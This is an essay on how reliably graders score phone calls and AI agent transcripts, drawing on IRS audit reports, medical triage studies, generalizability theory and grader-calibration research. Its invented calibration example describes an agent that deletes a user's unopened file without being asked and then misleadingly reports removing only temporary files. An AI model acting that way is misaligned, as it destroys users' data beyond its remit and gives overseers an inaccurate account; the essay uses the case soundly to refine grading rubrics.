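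### Keeping the evidence

In 2006 the IRS was about to replace the notes with recordings, which it planned to erase within about six months. The review office saw no problem, because it would keep the score records for three years. TIGTA objected that the accuracy rates would then generally be impossible to audit. A score record contains the reviewer's verdicts and a short summary by the same reviewer. Without the recording, an auditor can check that the IRS added up the scores correctly, but not whether the reviewer scored the call correctly.

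Keeping the recordings of the evaluated calls would not have required much storage. The help line handled about 31 million call segments in the 2005 budget year, and reviewers evaluated about 45,000 of them to calculate the accuracy rates, so the IRS needed to keep only about one recording in 700.

The 2024 manual partly follows this principle. The recording system deletes ordinary calls after 60 days and reviewed calls after 18 months, while the score records are kept for seven years. An auditor can re-score a reviewed call during those 18 months, but for the remaining five and a half years only the score is available. Staff may also destroy the source documents for these reviews once they have validated the data entry, which confirms only that the score was entered correctly.

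The recording system captures the representative's screen on only 10% of calls. On the rest, a second grader can hear what the representative said about an account but cannot see the search that led to it. An agent transcript without tool call results lacks the same kind of evidence. For every graded run behind a published score, a developer should keep the full transcript with those results, the final state of the database, and the version of the rubric. If a model judge did the grading, the developer should also keep its exact version and instructions, or a later change in scores will be hard to explain.

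### The 2019 audit

For TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment of Service to Taxpayers* (2019), auditors rescored random samples of calls that the central reviewers had scored between January and April 2018, then compared the results.

| | Tax law | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the sample | 111 | 116 |
| Calls on which the reviewer missed an accuracy error | 8 (7.2%) | 5 (4.3%) |
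| Likely share among all reviewed calls (90% confidence) | 3.7% to 12.5% | 1.7% to 8.8% |
| Published accuracy, 2018 tax season | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy with the missed errors counted | about 88% | about 92% |

The last row subtracts the missed errors from the published rates. The result is rough because the IRS weights its rates by the number of calls at each site.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Let $b$ be the number of calls that the reviewers passed and the auditors failed, $c$ the number that the reviewers failed and the auditors passed, and $n$ the number of calls. Then

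$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{inflation of the pass rate} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

If the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, they cancel and the average is right. If $c$ is zero, every disagreement raises the average.

The table assumes that the reviewers failed 5 of the 111 tax law calls, about as many as the published rate implies. It compares the audit's result with an invented case in which the eight disagreements split evenly.

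| | All eight are missed errors | Four in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the call | 98 | 102 |
| Both fail the call | 5 | 1 |
| Only the auditors fail it | 8 | 4 |
| Only the reviewers fail it | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Reviewers' pass rate | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Auditors' pass rate | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Percent agreement is the same in both cases, although the reviewers' average is seven points too high in one and correct in the other. Kappa is higher in the case with the inflated average, because the reviewers and auditors agree on more of the failures there. Neither statistic shows the direction of the disagreements, so anyone who checks graders should report $b$ and $c$ separately.

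In the left column, 13 calls had accuracy errors by the auditors' standard, and the reviewers found 5 of them. A second grader who re-scores only the failed calls would miss the other 8. Catching such misses requires someone to re-score a random sample of the passed calls too, preferably without seeing the first score.

### When the reviewer cannot tell

Some of the disagreement came from a rule for doubtful cases. Reviewers used a flowchart to decide whether a representative's mistake counted against customer accuracy, and they recorded no accuracy error unless they definitely knew that the mistake would affect the taxpayer. The 2006 audit describes an earlier version, in which reviewers recorded an error if the answer directly conflicted with IRS guidelines or if they could "definitively determine" that it had harmed the customer.

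The auditors gave refund calls as an example. The representative has to confirm whether the money will come by cheque or direct deposit, check the bank details if it is a deposit, and tell the caller to allow nine weeks. If the representative skips part of this, the reviewer usually cannot know whether the omission harmed the caller. The auditors noted that direct deposits generally arrive within 21 days, while cheques can take up to nine weeks. A taxpayer who doesn't know how long the wait will be might borrow against the refund or sell belongings to pay bills. The auditors wanted the IRS to remove the flowchart from the reviewers' procedures.

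The rule is defensible because broken procedures are already measured separately, and because a fixed default makes reviewers more consistent than they would be if each had to guess at possible harm. But a reviewer hears one call and seldom learns what the taxpayer did next, so doubt is common, and under the rule each doubtful case passes. The opposite default would be just as consistent but would lower the rate.

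A third verdict, "cannot tell", would show how many calls were doubtful. If graders find 88 of 100 calls right, 4 wrong and 8 doubtful, accuracy is 96% under the IRS rule, which counts doubtful calls as right, and 88% if they are counted as wrong. A reader who sees all three counts can work out both figures. Agent runs raise the same problem whenever the transcript ends before the consequences appear, for example when an agent promises a delivery date without checking the stock. Graders could overuse this verdict to avoid hard decisions, so the rubric would need to say when it applies.

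The auditors and the review office also disagreed about the software that leads representatives through the questions for each tax topic. IRS procedures require representatives to use it, with rare exceptions. On one call, the auditors charged an accuracy error because the representative had not followed the software's questions, and officials from the review office disputed the charge. In 2003, the IRS's own scoring had counted an answer as inaccurate if the representative skipped a question in the standard guide.

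IRS managers did not accept all of the auditors' findings. The published report blacks out the details of the calls, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors the reviewers overlooked and how many they excused under the rule. Reviewers could catch overlooked errors by listening more carefully, but the IRS would have to decide whether to keep the rule that excused the others. TIGTA recommended that the IRS ensure reviewers score calls properly. The IRS agreed, but planned only to continue its existing procedures, which included checks by team leads, analysts and managers. The auditors replied that this did not address the problem, because they had found that reviewers were not following those procedures. On any call that the flowchart decided, following the procedures more closely would have produced the same score. The edition of the IRS's *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management,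 Campus Collection, Campus Examination* that took effect in October 2023 still includes a flowchart for customer accuracy as an exhibit, though the reviewers' rule for doubtful cases may have changed since the audit.

The missed errors also cast doubt on the published rise in accuracy on tax law calls, from 89.0% in the 2005 budget year to 95.4% in 2018. That rise of 6.4 points is smaller than the 7.2% of calls with missed errors in the 2018 sample, so more lenient scoring could in principle explain all of it. But reviewers in 2005 may have missed just as many errors, in which case service did improve. Re-scoring the 2005 calls might have settled the question, but the IRS had no recordings of them and planned to destroy the notes in October 2006.

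### The service in 2025

TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) assessed the telephone service, not the reviewers. Auditors listened to 200 recordings from five telephone lines, drawn from nearly 3.8 million calls between February and May 2025. They found problems with 52 calls (26%). On 22 calls, the line dropped, the representative disconnected the call, or a promised transfer never happened. On 20, the caller spent too long on hold. Representatives gave inaccurate information on 14 calls and were discourteous or hard to follow on seven. Nine calls had more than one of these problems.

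The 26% is consistent with an accuracy rate in the nineties because most of these faults don't count against customer accuracy. For instance, when a representative transfers a call without acting on the caller's issue, reviewers should mark customer accuracy as "not applicable" under the IRS manual, which excludes the call from that rate. The auditors drew extra calls from the smaller lines, so the 14 inaccurate calls don't imply a 7% error rate for all callers.

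The IRS's own reviewers found many of the same faults. Their annual reports from October 2020 to July 2025 repeatedly list improper transfers, incomplete research, discourtesy, and failure to explain the next steps or how long they would take. Managers respond by assigning a training video or a job aid, but no rule requires them or the review office to check that the correction took place or was adequate. TIGTA attributes the lack of improvement to this gap. IRS managers said high staff turnover also contributes.

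## Medical phone calls: how many graders a reliable score needs

At the IRS, one reviewer normally scored each call, and auditors rescored only a small sample. Researchers who study medical phone lines have had several people score the same calls, and sometimes had one person score a call twice. This lets them separate real differences between calls from differences between graders, and calculate how many graders a reliable score needs.

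### Eight graders and 114 calls

When people in the Netherlands fall ill at night or at the weekend, they phone a cooperative of general practitioners. A triage nurse asks about the symptoms, decides how urgent the problem is, and gives advice or arranges for a doctor to see the patient. In *Development and testing of the KERNset* (2017), Smits, Keizer and colleagues tested a rubric for grading these calls. The KERNset has 24 criteria: 13 medical, 10 about communication, and one that counts as both. Graders score each criterion from 0, for something the nurse wrongly left out, to 4, for something she could not have done better, or mark it as not applicable.

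The eight graders had used similar forms to score calls for an average of 5.5 years. They received a manual, took a four-hour course and practised at home. Three graders scored each of the 114 calls, one from the cooperative that had taken the call and two from elsewhere. After a four-week break, each grader rescored six or seven calls. The table compares the two outside graders' scores with each other, and each grader's second scores with the first.

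| Part of the rubric | Two graders, exact match | Same grader twice, exact match | Two graders, within one point | Same grader twice, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 48.0% | 60.8% | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| Triage and follow-up | 50.9% | 63.9% | 73.5% | 86.5% |
| Ending the call | 25.4% | 47.1% | 60.5% | 70.2% |
| General | 36.8% | 52.7% | 72.5% | 86.2% |
| Medical criteria | 51.6% | 64.6% | 73.1% | 84.3% |
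| Communication criteria | 39.3% | 59.1% | 72.9% | 84.0% |
| All criteria | 44.9% | 55.1% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

Experienced graders who scored the same recorded call twice gave exactly the same score on only 55.1% of criteria, and came within one point on 84.1%. The first figure may be slightly too low. The four parts of the rubric average 59.1%, so the overall rate and the rate for communication were probably swapped. Either way, the graders changed more than four scores in ten.

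Self-agreement limits how well different people can agree. Let $p_k$ be the chance that one grader gives a criterion the score $k$, and $q_k$ the chance that another does. If they score independently, then

$$\sum_k p_k q_k \le \sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2 \; \sum_k q_k^2}$$

The left side is the chance that the two graders match, and the right side is the geometric mean of the rates at which each would match their own scores. The graders' average agreement with each other therefore can't exceed their average self-agreement. If they remembered some of their first scores, the true limit is lower.

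Two different graders gave the same score on 44.9% of criteria and different scores on about 55%. Of those 55 percentage points, 41 to 45 would remain even if everyone applied the same standard, because each grader is inconsistent. Only the other 10 to 14 come from differences between graders. Those differences account for a larger share of the large disagreements. Two graders were more than one point apart on 27.5% of criteria, compared with 15.9% for one grader on two occasions.

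The gap between graders' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other was largest on the two criteria about the end of the call, which cover whether the nurse made sure that the caller understood the plan and agreed with it. On the criterion about agreeing with the plan, two graders gave the same score on 23.7% of calls, compared with about 25% expected by chance given how often graders used each score. Yet graders were fairly consistent with themselves on this part of the rubric, so each probably interpreted the wording differently. Clearer definitions could help more here than on intake questions.

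Some of the high match rates overstate how well the graders agreed. Two graders matched on 85.1% of calls when they judged how the nurse reacted to a change in the patient's condition. But 91% of all scores on that criterion were "not applicable", so chance alone would produce matches on about 83% of calls. Smits and colleagues dropped the criterion from the final version.

The graders also differed in severity. Their average scores ranged from 2.42 to 3.30, although the researchers had distributed the calls at random. In one analysis, the researchers counted an average below 2.5 as inadequate, and the most severe grader's average fell below that cutoff.

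Cronbach's alpha, which papers often report as the reliability of a rubric, reflects none of this. It was 0.94 for the medical criteria, close to its maximum of 1. Alpha measures whether scores on different criteria rise and fall together. That can happen because the criteria overlap, or because a grader who likes a call scores it higher on everything, so we can't tell from alpha whether a second grader would agree.

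A Danish team later revised the KERNset, added a description of every score to the manual, and trained 24 doctors for two days. In *Quality of out-of-hours telephone triage by general practitioners and nurses*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues compared each doctor's overall ratings of one call on two occasions, usually about six weeks apart. The intraclass correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for different doctors rating the same 24 calls. The researchers think experienced doctors hold different opinions about good triage. If they are right, a reliable score needs more doctors, because asking the same doctor to score a call again would add little.

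### Splitting the variation in scores

In remote New South Wales, nurses and medical students often work without a doctor on site. When a patient needs one, they phone the Royal Flying Doctor Service and hand over the case. *Am I getting an accurate picture* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) analysed 132 gradings of 55 such calls. The graders were flying doctors who took the calls and academics who listened to recordings. They scored six criteria, such as the patient's history and the caller's recommendation, from 0 to 3 according to how much prompting the caller needed. They also gave an overall score for how confident they were that they had an accurate picture of the patient.

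Moore and colleagues used generalizability theory, a method that splits the variation in scores by its source. It treats each score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{call} + \text{grader} + \text{call} \times \text{grader}$$

The call term is how far this call is above or below average. The grader term is the grader's severity. The last term is one grader's particular reaction to one call.

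Suppose Ana gives two calls 2.5 and 1.5. Ben gives them 2.0 and 1.0, so he ranks them the same way but is more severe. Chloe gives them 1.5 and 2.5. Her average equals Ana's, but she prefers the other call, and the call-by-grader term captures that difference.

For the average score on the six criteria, the variances were:

- 0.159 between calls (40% of the total)
- 0.088 from severity (22%)
- 0.146 from call-by-grader differences (37%)

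Moore and colleagues describe the third part as consistent differences in how graders respond to particular calls. But without repeat scores by the same grader, it also includes inconsistency in each grader's own scoring, which the KERNset figures suggest can be large.

Only the first part is what a score is meant to capture. If each call gets its own set of $n$ graders, averaging their scores divides the other two parts by $n$:

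$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{call}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{call} \times \text{grader}}}{n}}$$

The two grader-related variances add up to 0.234, so the reliability is

$$n=1:\ \frac{0.159}{0.159+0.234}=0.40 \qquad n=4:\ \frac{0.159}{0.159+0.0585}=0.73 \qquad n=6:\ \frac{0.159}{0.159+0.039}=0.80$$

With one grader, the standard error is √0.234, or 0.48 points on the scale from 0 to 3. The real quality of the calls has a standard deviation of √0.159, or 0.40 points, so a single grader's typical error is larger than the typical difference between a call and the average. Averaging four graders' scores halves the standard error to 0.24 points.

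Moore and colleagues consider 0.80 suitable for high-stakes decisions and 0.73 suitable for feedback to learners. To find the number of graders for a target reliability $R$, turn the formula round:

$$n = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{call} \times \text{grader}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{call}}}$$

The number of graders needed depends on the calls as well as the graders. If the variance between calls had been half as large, a reliability of 0.80 would have required twelve graders instead of six. Six may therefore not suit other developers, but they can have several people grade a few dozen of their own runs, estimate the three variances, and calculate the number from those. Even Moore and colleagues' estimates are rough, because they had only 55 calls.

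### The same graders on every call

The formula assumes that different calls get different graders. If the same people score every call, their severity shifts all the scores equally without changing the ranking, so the 0.088 drops out of the formula. The table shows the reliability that Moore and colleagues calculated under both arrangements, for the overall score and the six criteria.

| Graders per call | Six criteria, different graders | Six criteria, same graders | Overall score, different graders | Overall score, same graders |
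|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

If the same four people score every call, their scores are about as reliable as those from a group of six whose members change from call to call. This gain applies only to ranking the calls. If each call has to reach a fixed pass mark, a severe panel will still fail too many, because its severity affects every score.

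### When one grader per call is enough

A developer who wants to know which of two agents is better needs reliable averages, and the scores of individual runs can stay rough. Suppose that the developer can pay for 240 gradings of each agent, that runs vary as much as the handover calls did, and that the same graders score equal shares of both agents' runs. Severity then cancels out of the comparison. The remaining standard error of each agent's average is

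$$\sqrt{\frac{0.159 + 0.146/6}{40}} = 0.068 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.159 + 0.146}{240}} = 0.036$$

The first figure is for 40 runs with six graders each, and the second is for 240 runs with one grader each. Spreading the gradings over more runs nearly halves the error because it also averages out chance variation in which runs the developer picked.

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) used this design to compare 1,294 Danish calls handled by general practitioners, nurses and other physicians. One doctor scored each call. The researchers would have preferred several doctors per call, but grading was too slow. In the earlier test of the rubric, doctors had needed 20 to 30 minutes per call, and at that speed grading every call once takes over 400 hours.

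The researchers assigned calls to graders at random, which keeps severe graders from being concentrated on one group's calls. But random assignment does not remove bias towards a group, and the doctors who graded tended to score their own profession's calls more kindly. None of the graders were nurses, so nurses could not benefit in the same way. After the researchers adjusted for this bias, most comparisons moved in the nurses' favour. For example, nurses' risk of a poor score for prioritising a caller's problems fell from 0.94 to 0.81 times that of general practitioners, although neither figure is statistically distinguishable from equal risk.

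Another way to deal with severity is to use one grader for the whole study. Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, tested software that suggests questions to Norwegian triage nurses. The nurses handled 15 simulated cases without the software and, five months later, the same cases with it. Two researchers scored 20 calls and discussed the results. One of them then scored the rest without knowing which round a call came from. Average medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10 across 320 pairs of calls. The grader's severity affected both rounds equally, but another grader might have reacted differently to the calls made with the software.

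Even very unreliable ratings can show differences between groups of calls. In *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020), 15 experts judged the safety of 135 calls about chest discomfort. The service had missed a heart attack or a similar emergency in 15 of the calls, and the experts did not know which calls these were. They rated 73.3% of them unsafe, compared with 22.5% of the others. But the intraclass correlation was 0.16. If that is the reliability of one expert's rating, 21 experts would have to rate a call to give its score a reliability of 0.80. The ratings could support a claim that missed emergencies tend to follow worse triage, but one expert's rating would be a poor basis for disciplining a nurse.

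### Checklists and overall impressions

In the handover study, the overall score needed about ten graders for a reliability of 0.80, compared with six for the criteria. Only 28% of the variation in the overall score came from differences between calls, while 51% came from call-by-grader differences. The overall score was probably less reliable because each grader could decide privately what mattered most. When graders give six separate scores, they all have to consider the same things, and some of their mistakes average out.

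*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite. Eight graders watched films of 22 young doctors who each treated a simulated emergency patient. For each critical action on a checklist, such as giving oxygen, the graders marked yes or no for whether the doctor did it correctly and yes or no for whether it was on time. A reliability of 0.80 required 13 graders for the "correct" marks, five for the "on time" marks and four for a single overall score from 1 to 10. In discussions afterwards, the graders, who came from different medical specialties, disagreed about which actions on the list were relevant.

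The word "checklist" makes the two results seem to conflict more than they do. Moore and colleagues' six criteria were broad judgments on a four-point scale. Dankbaar and colleagues' form also had six broad clinical questions, on a seven-point scale, and these needed only four graders, the same as the overall score. The list of yes-or-no actions did badly. Three broad questions about communication did just as badly and needed 13 graders, so broad wording doesn't guarantee that a few graders will be enough.

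A list of actions can also miss quality that graders see. In the emergency course, the average checklist score was 40% on a case of severe bleeding and at least 92% on the other three cases. The overall scores hardly differed, at 7.44 on the bleeding case and between 6.87 and 7.47 on the others. Either the young doctors handled the bleeding patient well in ways that the list did not cover, or the graders' overall scores were too generous. Across all 144 participants, the checklist had a correlation of only 0.19 with the overall score, compared with 0.85 for the broad questions.

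Dankbaar and colleagues suggest that checklists reward the thoroughness typical of novices, while an expert may reach the right answer in fewer steps. The same could happen with agents if a criterion gives credit for asking the customer for a booking number, which would penalise an agent that finds the number in the database. The rubric should instead give credit for identifying the right booking, unless the question itself serves a purpose, such as checking the customer's identity.

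A score on one criterion can also depend on someone else's behaviour. The handover scale measured how much prompting the caller needed, but some flying doctors asked questions early, especially when they were short of time. The academics found those recordings hard to score because they couldn't tell whether the caller would have given the information unprompted. Graders face the same difficulty when an agent talks to an impatient customer, or to a language model playing one. An overall score doesn't solve this, but it lets the grader make allowances.

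Where it is practical to collect both kinds of score, each can be used to check the other. A run that meets every criterion but makes a poor overall impression is worth reading again, because either the rubric has a gap or the grader reacted to something irrelevant.

### A high match rate with little agreement

Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, had seven junior doctors grade summaries of 31 phone calls about heart attack patients. GPT-4o had written the summaries from automatic transcripts. Two doctors listened to each call but scored only its summary, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness.

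The two doctors gave the same score in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the KERNset, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. Three quarters of all ratings were a 5, so two doctors who gave fives at random at that rate would both give a 5 about 56% of the time. The individual kappas ranged from −0.23 to 1. Each pair of doctors shared at most two summaries, so each kappa came from no more than 16 pairs of scores.

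In terms of generalizability theory, the summaries may have been so similar in quality that graders had little real variation to detect. If so, adding graders would raise reliability only slowly, and a harder set of calls might help more. The researchers had in fact chosen recordings that were rich in information.

An unclear criterion added to the disagreement. The doctors grading the summaries had to penalise anything they could not verify in the recording. In one call, the referring doctor mentioned confusion and a history of liver disease, and the model's summary named the brain disorder that links the two. Graders penalised such inferences even when they were medically sound. Wrenn and colleagues suggest scoring invented details and valid inferences separately.

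Graders disagreed much more on five summaries than on the rest, and the same doctor was one of the two graders on all five. This doctor gave the lower average score on four of them. A severity analysis would flag the doctor as an outlier, but the doctor's comments were very thorough and often described missing information that could have changed the patient's treatment. The other graders knew the study's hypothesis and may have been too lenient. Someone should check such a grader's comments against the recordings before averaging out that grader's scores or sending the grader for retraining.

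## Calibration sessions: how they work and whether they help

In what call centres call a calibration session, several graders score the same transcript separately, then compare scores, explain their reasoning and settle the differences. This can help show whether an outlying grader is careless or unusually observant, and it can expose an unclear criterion within minutes. It is less certain to make the graders agree on the next transcript, since controlled tests of similar training, mostly from medicine and workplace appraisal, have given mixed results.

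### A session step by step

The University of Wisconsin Survey Center has 15 staff who grade its telephone interviewers. They score six main criteria, such as whether the interviewer read each question word for word, on a five-point scale. Klein, in *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors*, describes how they calibrate (CATI stands for computer-assisted telephone interviewing). The US government guidance in *Call Calibration* follows a similar pattern. A full session, with a re-test at the end, goes like this:

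1. The supervisor chooses a transcript that raises a difficult issue, since graders learn little from one that everybody would pass.
2. Every grader scores it alone, on the same form, and writes down the evidence for each score.
3. The facilitator collects the scores and shows them all at once.
4. The group discusses the criteria one by one. Under the government guidance, one grader first summarises the call and lists where it lost points, and the graders take turns at this.
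5. The group settles a reference score and records the reason for it.
6. Someone rewrites any criterion that caused trouble, and the facilitator sends the decisions to everyone who took part.
7. Everyone scores a new transcript alone.

Wisconsin spreads calibration over three months. The graders begin with a "benchmark", a recording that they score alone and don't discuss until everyone has finished. They then have a group session and grade a round of live interviews in pairs. The pairs rotate because two people can agree with each other and still differ from everyone else. A second benchmark shows whether the graders' scores have moved closer together. Klein reports that the staff strongly supported the scheme, but gives no agreement figures.

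Calibration sessions are slow. In Wisconsin, the group spends several hours on one recording. The government guidance proposes covering five or six calls in a meeting of at least an hour, which leaves about ten minutes per call if the meeting lasts only an hour. Graders of long agent runs can save time by reading the transcript beforehand and discussing mainly the criteria on which their scores differ.

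### An invented session about a deleted file

A user asks an agent to merge three monthly sales files into one. The run is short:

1. The agent lists the folder, which contains `jan.csv`, `feb.csv`, `mar.csv` and `mar_old.csv`.
2. It writes a working file, `merge_tmp.csv`, and then the result, `sales_q1.csv`.
3. It deletes `merge_tmp.csv` and `mar_old.csv`.
4. It tells the user that the merged file is ready and that it has removed its temporary files.

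One criterion in the rubric is "The agent takes no destructive action that the user did not request." Priya marks it "not met" and Tom marks it "met".

The facilitator asks Priya and Tom which steps they relied on before asking who is right. Priya points to step 3. Tom replies that the agent was cleaning up after itself, as a careful worker would. Priya accepts this for the working file. But the user never requested that deletion either, so it also fails the criterion as written, which means neither grader was applying the exact wording.

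Priya then points to step 1, which lists `mar_old.csv` before the agent had created anything. Tom had missed this. He argues that the name suggests an outdated file, but the agent never opened it or asked about it, and the user may have kept it for comparison. Tom changes his score. The group records "not met" with the step and the reason, and leaves the misleading final message to a separate criterion about accurate reports.

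Tom could correct his oversight by looking at the evidence again, but the wording would have caused the same dispute again. The group rewrites it: "The agent deletes or overwrites only files that it created during the run, unless the user requested or confirmed the change. Telling the user afterwards does not count as confirmation."

For the re-test, the facilitator picks two new runs. In one, the agent deletes only its own working files. In the other, it overwrites the user's settings while repairing a date format. The facilitator includes the harmless run to catch a grader who has learned to fail every deletion. Priya and Tom agree on both runs, which is encouraging but proves little, because two graders tossing coins would agree on both a quarter of the time.

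### Group pressure and senior graders

If Tom had been the team leader and had spoken first, Priya might have kept quiet, and the group would have recorded the wrong score with everyone apparently in agreement. Klein lists this as a drawback of group sessions, noting that group dynamics can keep some people from taking part.

Call-centre advice often treats a senior person's judgement as the standard for graders. PureCloud's *Calibration overview*, a help page from a software vendor, suggests comparing scores with those of an expert such as the team lead. An article on CustomerThink, a site for customer-service professionals, recommends that a manager from outside the grading team set the standard for each call, because graders can be consistent and still reward the wrong things. That reason is sensible, since somebody has to decide what the organisation wants from a call. But graders may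 also learn to predict the manager's opinion, and then their agreement is not evidence that the manager is right.

Under the ground rules in *Call Calibration*, participants should be able to speak without fear of retribution, but managers should warn anyone who grades by their own standards. Both rules can work together if graders are free to challenge a criterion during the session but have to follow the agreed wording afterwards. It also helps if graders submit written scores before anyone speaks and the most senior person speaks last.

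Having a senior grader impose an interpretation doesn't seem to make grading much more reliable. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2010), in *What makes marking reliable*, ran two experiments with examiners who marked written school exams in the UK. Neither example scripts with feedback nor discussion of the marking scheme made the marking more reliable. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* adds that some of the experienced history examiners' meetings sought a common interpretation by mutual agreement, while in others the Principal Examiner tried to impose one. Neither kind of meeting improved reliability.

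### Agreement before and after discussion

Only scores given before the discussion measure independent agreement. Suppose two graders match on 80 of 100 pass/fail verdicts, then settle the other 20 through discussion. Their agreement is now 100%, but the 80% better predicts how often they would match on new transcripts.

The settled scores may not be more accurate than the original ones. Suppose both graders were right on the 80 transcripts they agreed on, and each was right on ten of the 20 they disputed. Each grader was then right 90% of the time. If the junior grader always defers to the senior one, the settled scores are the senior grader's original scores, which are still 90% accurate.

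Discussing a transcript before scoring it also weakens the case for averaging. If each grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two graders' errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average of $n$ scores is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

If graders' errors are independent, $r$ is zero and averaging four graders' scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single grader's. If discussion raises $r$ to 0.5, averaging four graders reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones would. For the flying doctors' handover calls, the reliability of the four-grader average would then fall from 0.73 to 0.52.

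At the IRS appeals office, which reviews closed case files rather than phone calls, reviewers evaluate the same case independently. The office compares their ratings on each criterion, and then the group meets to discuss them. Wisconsin's pairs also score independently, but they discuss the interview before they give the interviewer a final score. A centre that kept only the final scores would lose its evidence of how much the graders had disagreed. Developers should keep both the independent and the final scores. They can use the independent scores to report agreement and the final scores as a reference for checking other graders.

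### The five-point target

*Call Calibration* suggests that a new team should aim for overall scores within five points, or 10 percent, of each other and then narrow the gap. Another guide with the same title, on a practitioner's blog, allows a gap of ten points for new graders or new forms and about five after a few sessions. Neither cites evidence for its numbers. Most advice on call-centre calibration comes from practitioners and vendors like these, and controlled studies of it are hard to find.

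The target is also harder for larger teams to meet, because the gap between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of graders. If graders' scores for a call are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, two graders will be 2.3 points apart on average, while the highest and lowest of eight will be 5.7 points apart. A pair would usually meet a five-point target, but an equally consistent team of eight would miss it more often than not.

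Two graders can give the same overall score by accident, when they take off the same number of points for different faults, so agreement on each criterion, measured over many transcripts, is a better target.

### Controlled tests of grader training

Frame-of-reference training is the best-supported kind of grader training. Trainers define what good and poor performance look like on each criterion, graders practise on examples, and the trainers explain what score each example deserves. It is close to a calibration session, except that its reference scores usually exist in advance.

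*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis of 29 studies, compared frame-of-reference training with three other kinds: lessons on common scoring errors, explanations of the criteria, and practice in observing and recording behaviour. According to the summary in *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020), all four kinds were moderately effective at what they aimed to improve, and frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy.

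Medical studies have been less encouraging. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies with some kind of comparison group, and only four had a positive result. Those four were about skills such as examining patients or writing evaluations. Another four studies covered surgical and other technical skills, and none found an effect. Many of the 14 were small enough to miss a real benefit. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of practical exams and also found inconsistent effects.

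The most rigorous study in that review tested a procedure much like a short calibration session. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, randomly assigned examiners from 12 UK medical schools to a session group or a control group, and 171 completed the study. Up to a week beforehand, both groups received the rubric and a training video with a practice performance to score. The session group then scored two films of a student advising a patient with asthma, one showing a good performance and the other a borderline one. After each film they saw an expert panel's score and reasons, and then they discussed both films for ten minutes. This took about 35 minutes in total. They then scored two new films of the same task, which the control group scored without a session.

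The session did not reduce the overall spread of scores. The median distance from the group average was 3.0 points out of 27 after the session and 2.5 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy, measured against the panel's scores, did not improve either. But the examiners became slightly more confident that their scores would match other people's, so participants' approval, like that of the Wisconsin staff, is weak evidence that a session works.

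Examiners whose first score was far from the average seemed to benefit. On the borderline film, their median distance from the average was 3.0 points with the session and 4.7 without it. But the control group's first film was also one of the two used to measure the result, so the examiners selected this way in that group had at least one distant score by definition. This could account for much of the gap.

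An earlier randomised trial, which Yeates and colleagues cite as finding no effect, shows why a comparison group matters. Thirty-one clinic teachers scored filmed consultations twice, four weeks apart. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who attended a workshop in between, and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting for it. For live consultations, reliability rose from 0.18 in the year before the workshop to 0.34 in the year after, but the typical error of a score stayed about the same, so the rise came from more variation between the performances, not from more consistent graders.

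By contrast, *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* reports a rise in the intraclass correlation from 0.04 to 0.64 after graders trained on a new rubric for teaching skills. This is a before-and-after comparison, so practice may explain part of the rise. Still, graders who begin with almost no agreement have far more to learn than experienced examiners. A trial by Watari and colleagues, which Thampy and colleagues review, found a similar pattern. Physical therapists who were given two 90-minute online discussions were still more accurate than the control group a month later, but those who had been accurate to begin with gained nothing.

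The amount of training may matter too. Yeates and colleagues contrast their own result with a programme by Kogan and colleagues, which used six hours of training over three months and moderately reduced the differences between graders. But across the studies that Thampy and colleagues review, longer training did not consistently work better. How graders spend the time may matter more. *Rater training*, an experiment with a stricter control group than in earlier studies, found that repeated scoring practice improved accuracy.

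### Understanding, severity and the rubric

These results conflict partly because they measure different things. A session can improve graders' understanding of the rubric, change how harshly they grade, or lead to a better rubric, and a single agreement figure combines these effects.

Graders show that they understand a criterion by telling better work from worse on it. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a measure of this kind, the correlation between a grader's scores and the reference scores on each criterion. Constant differences in severity don't affect a correlation, so graders could improve on this measure and still disagree about who passes.

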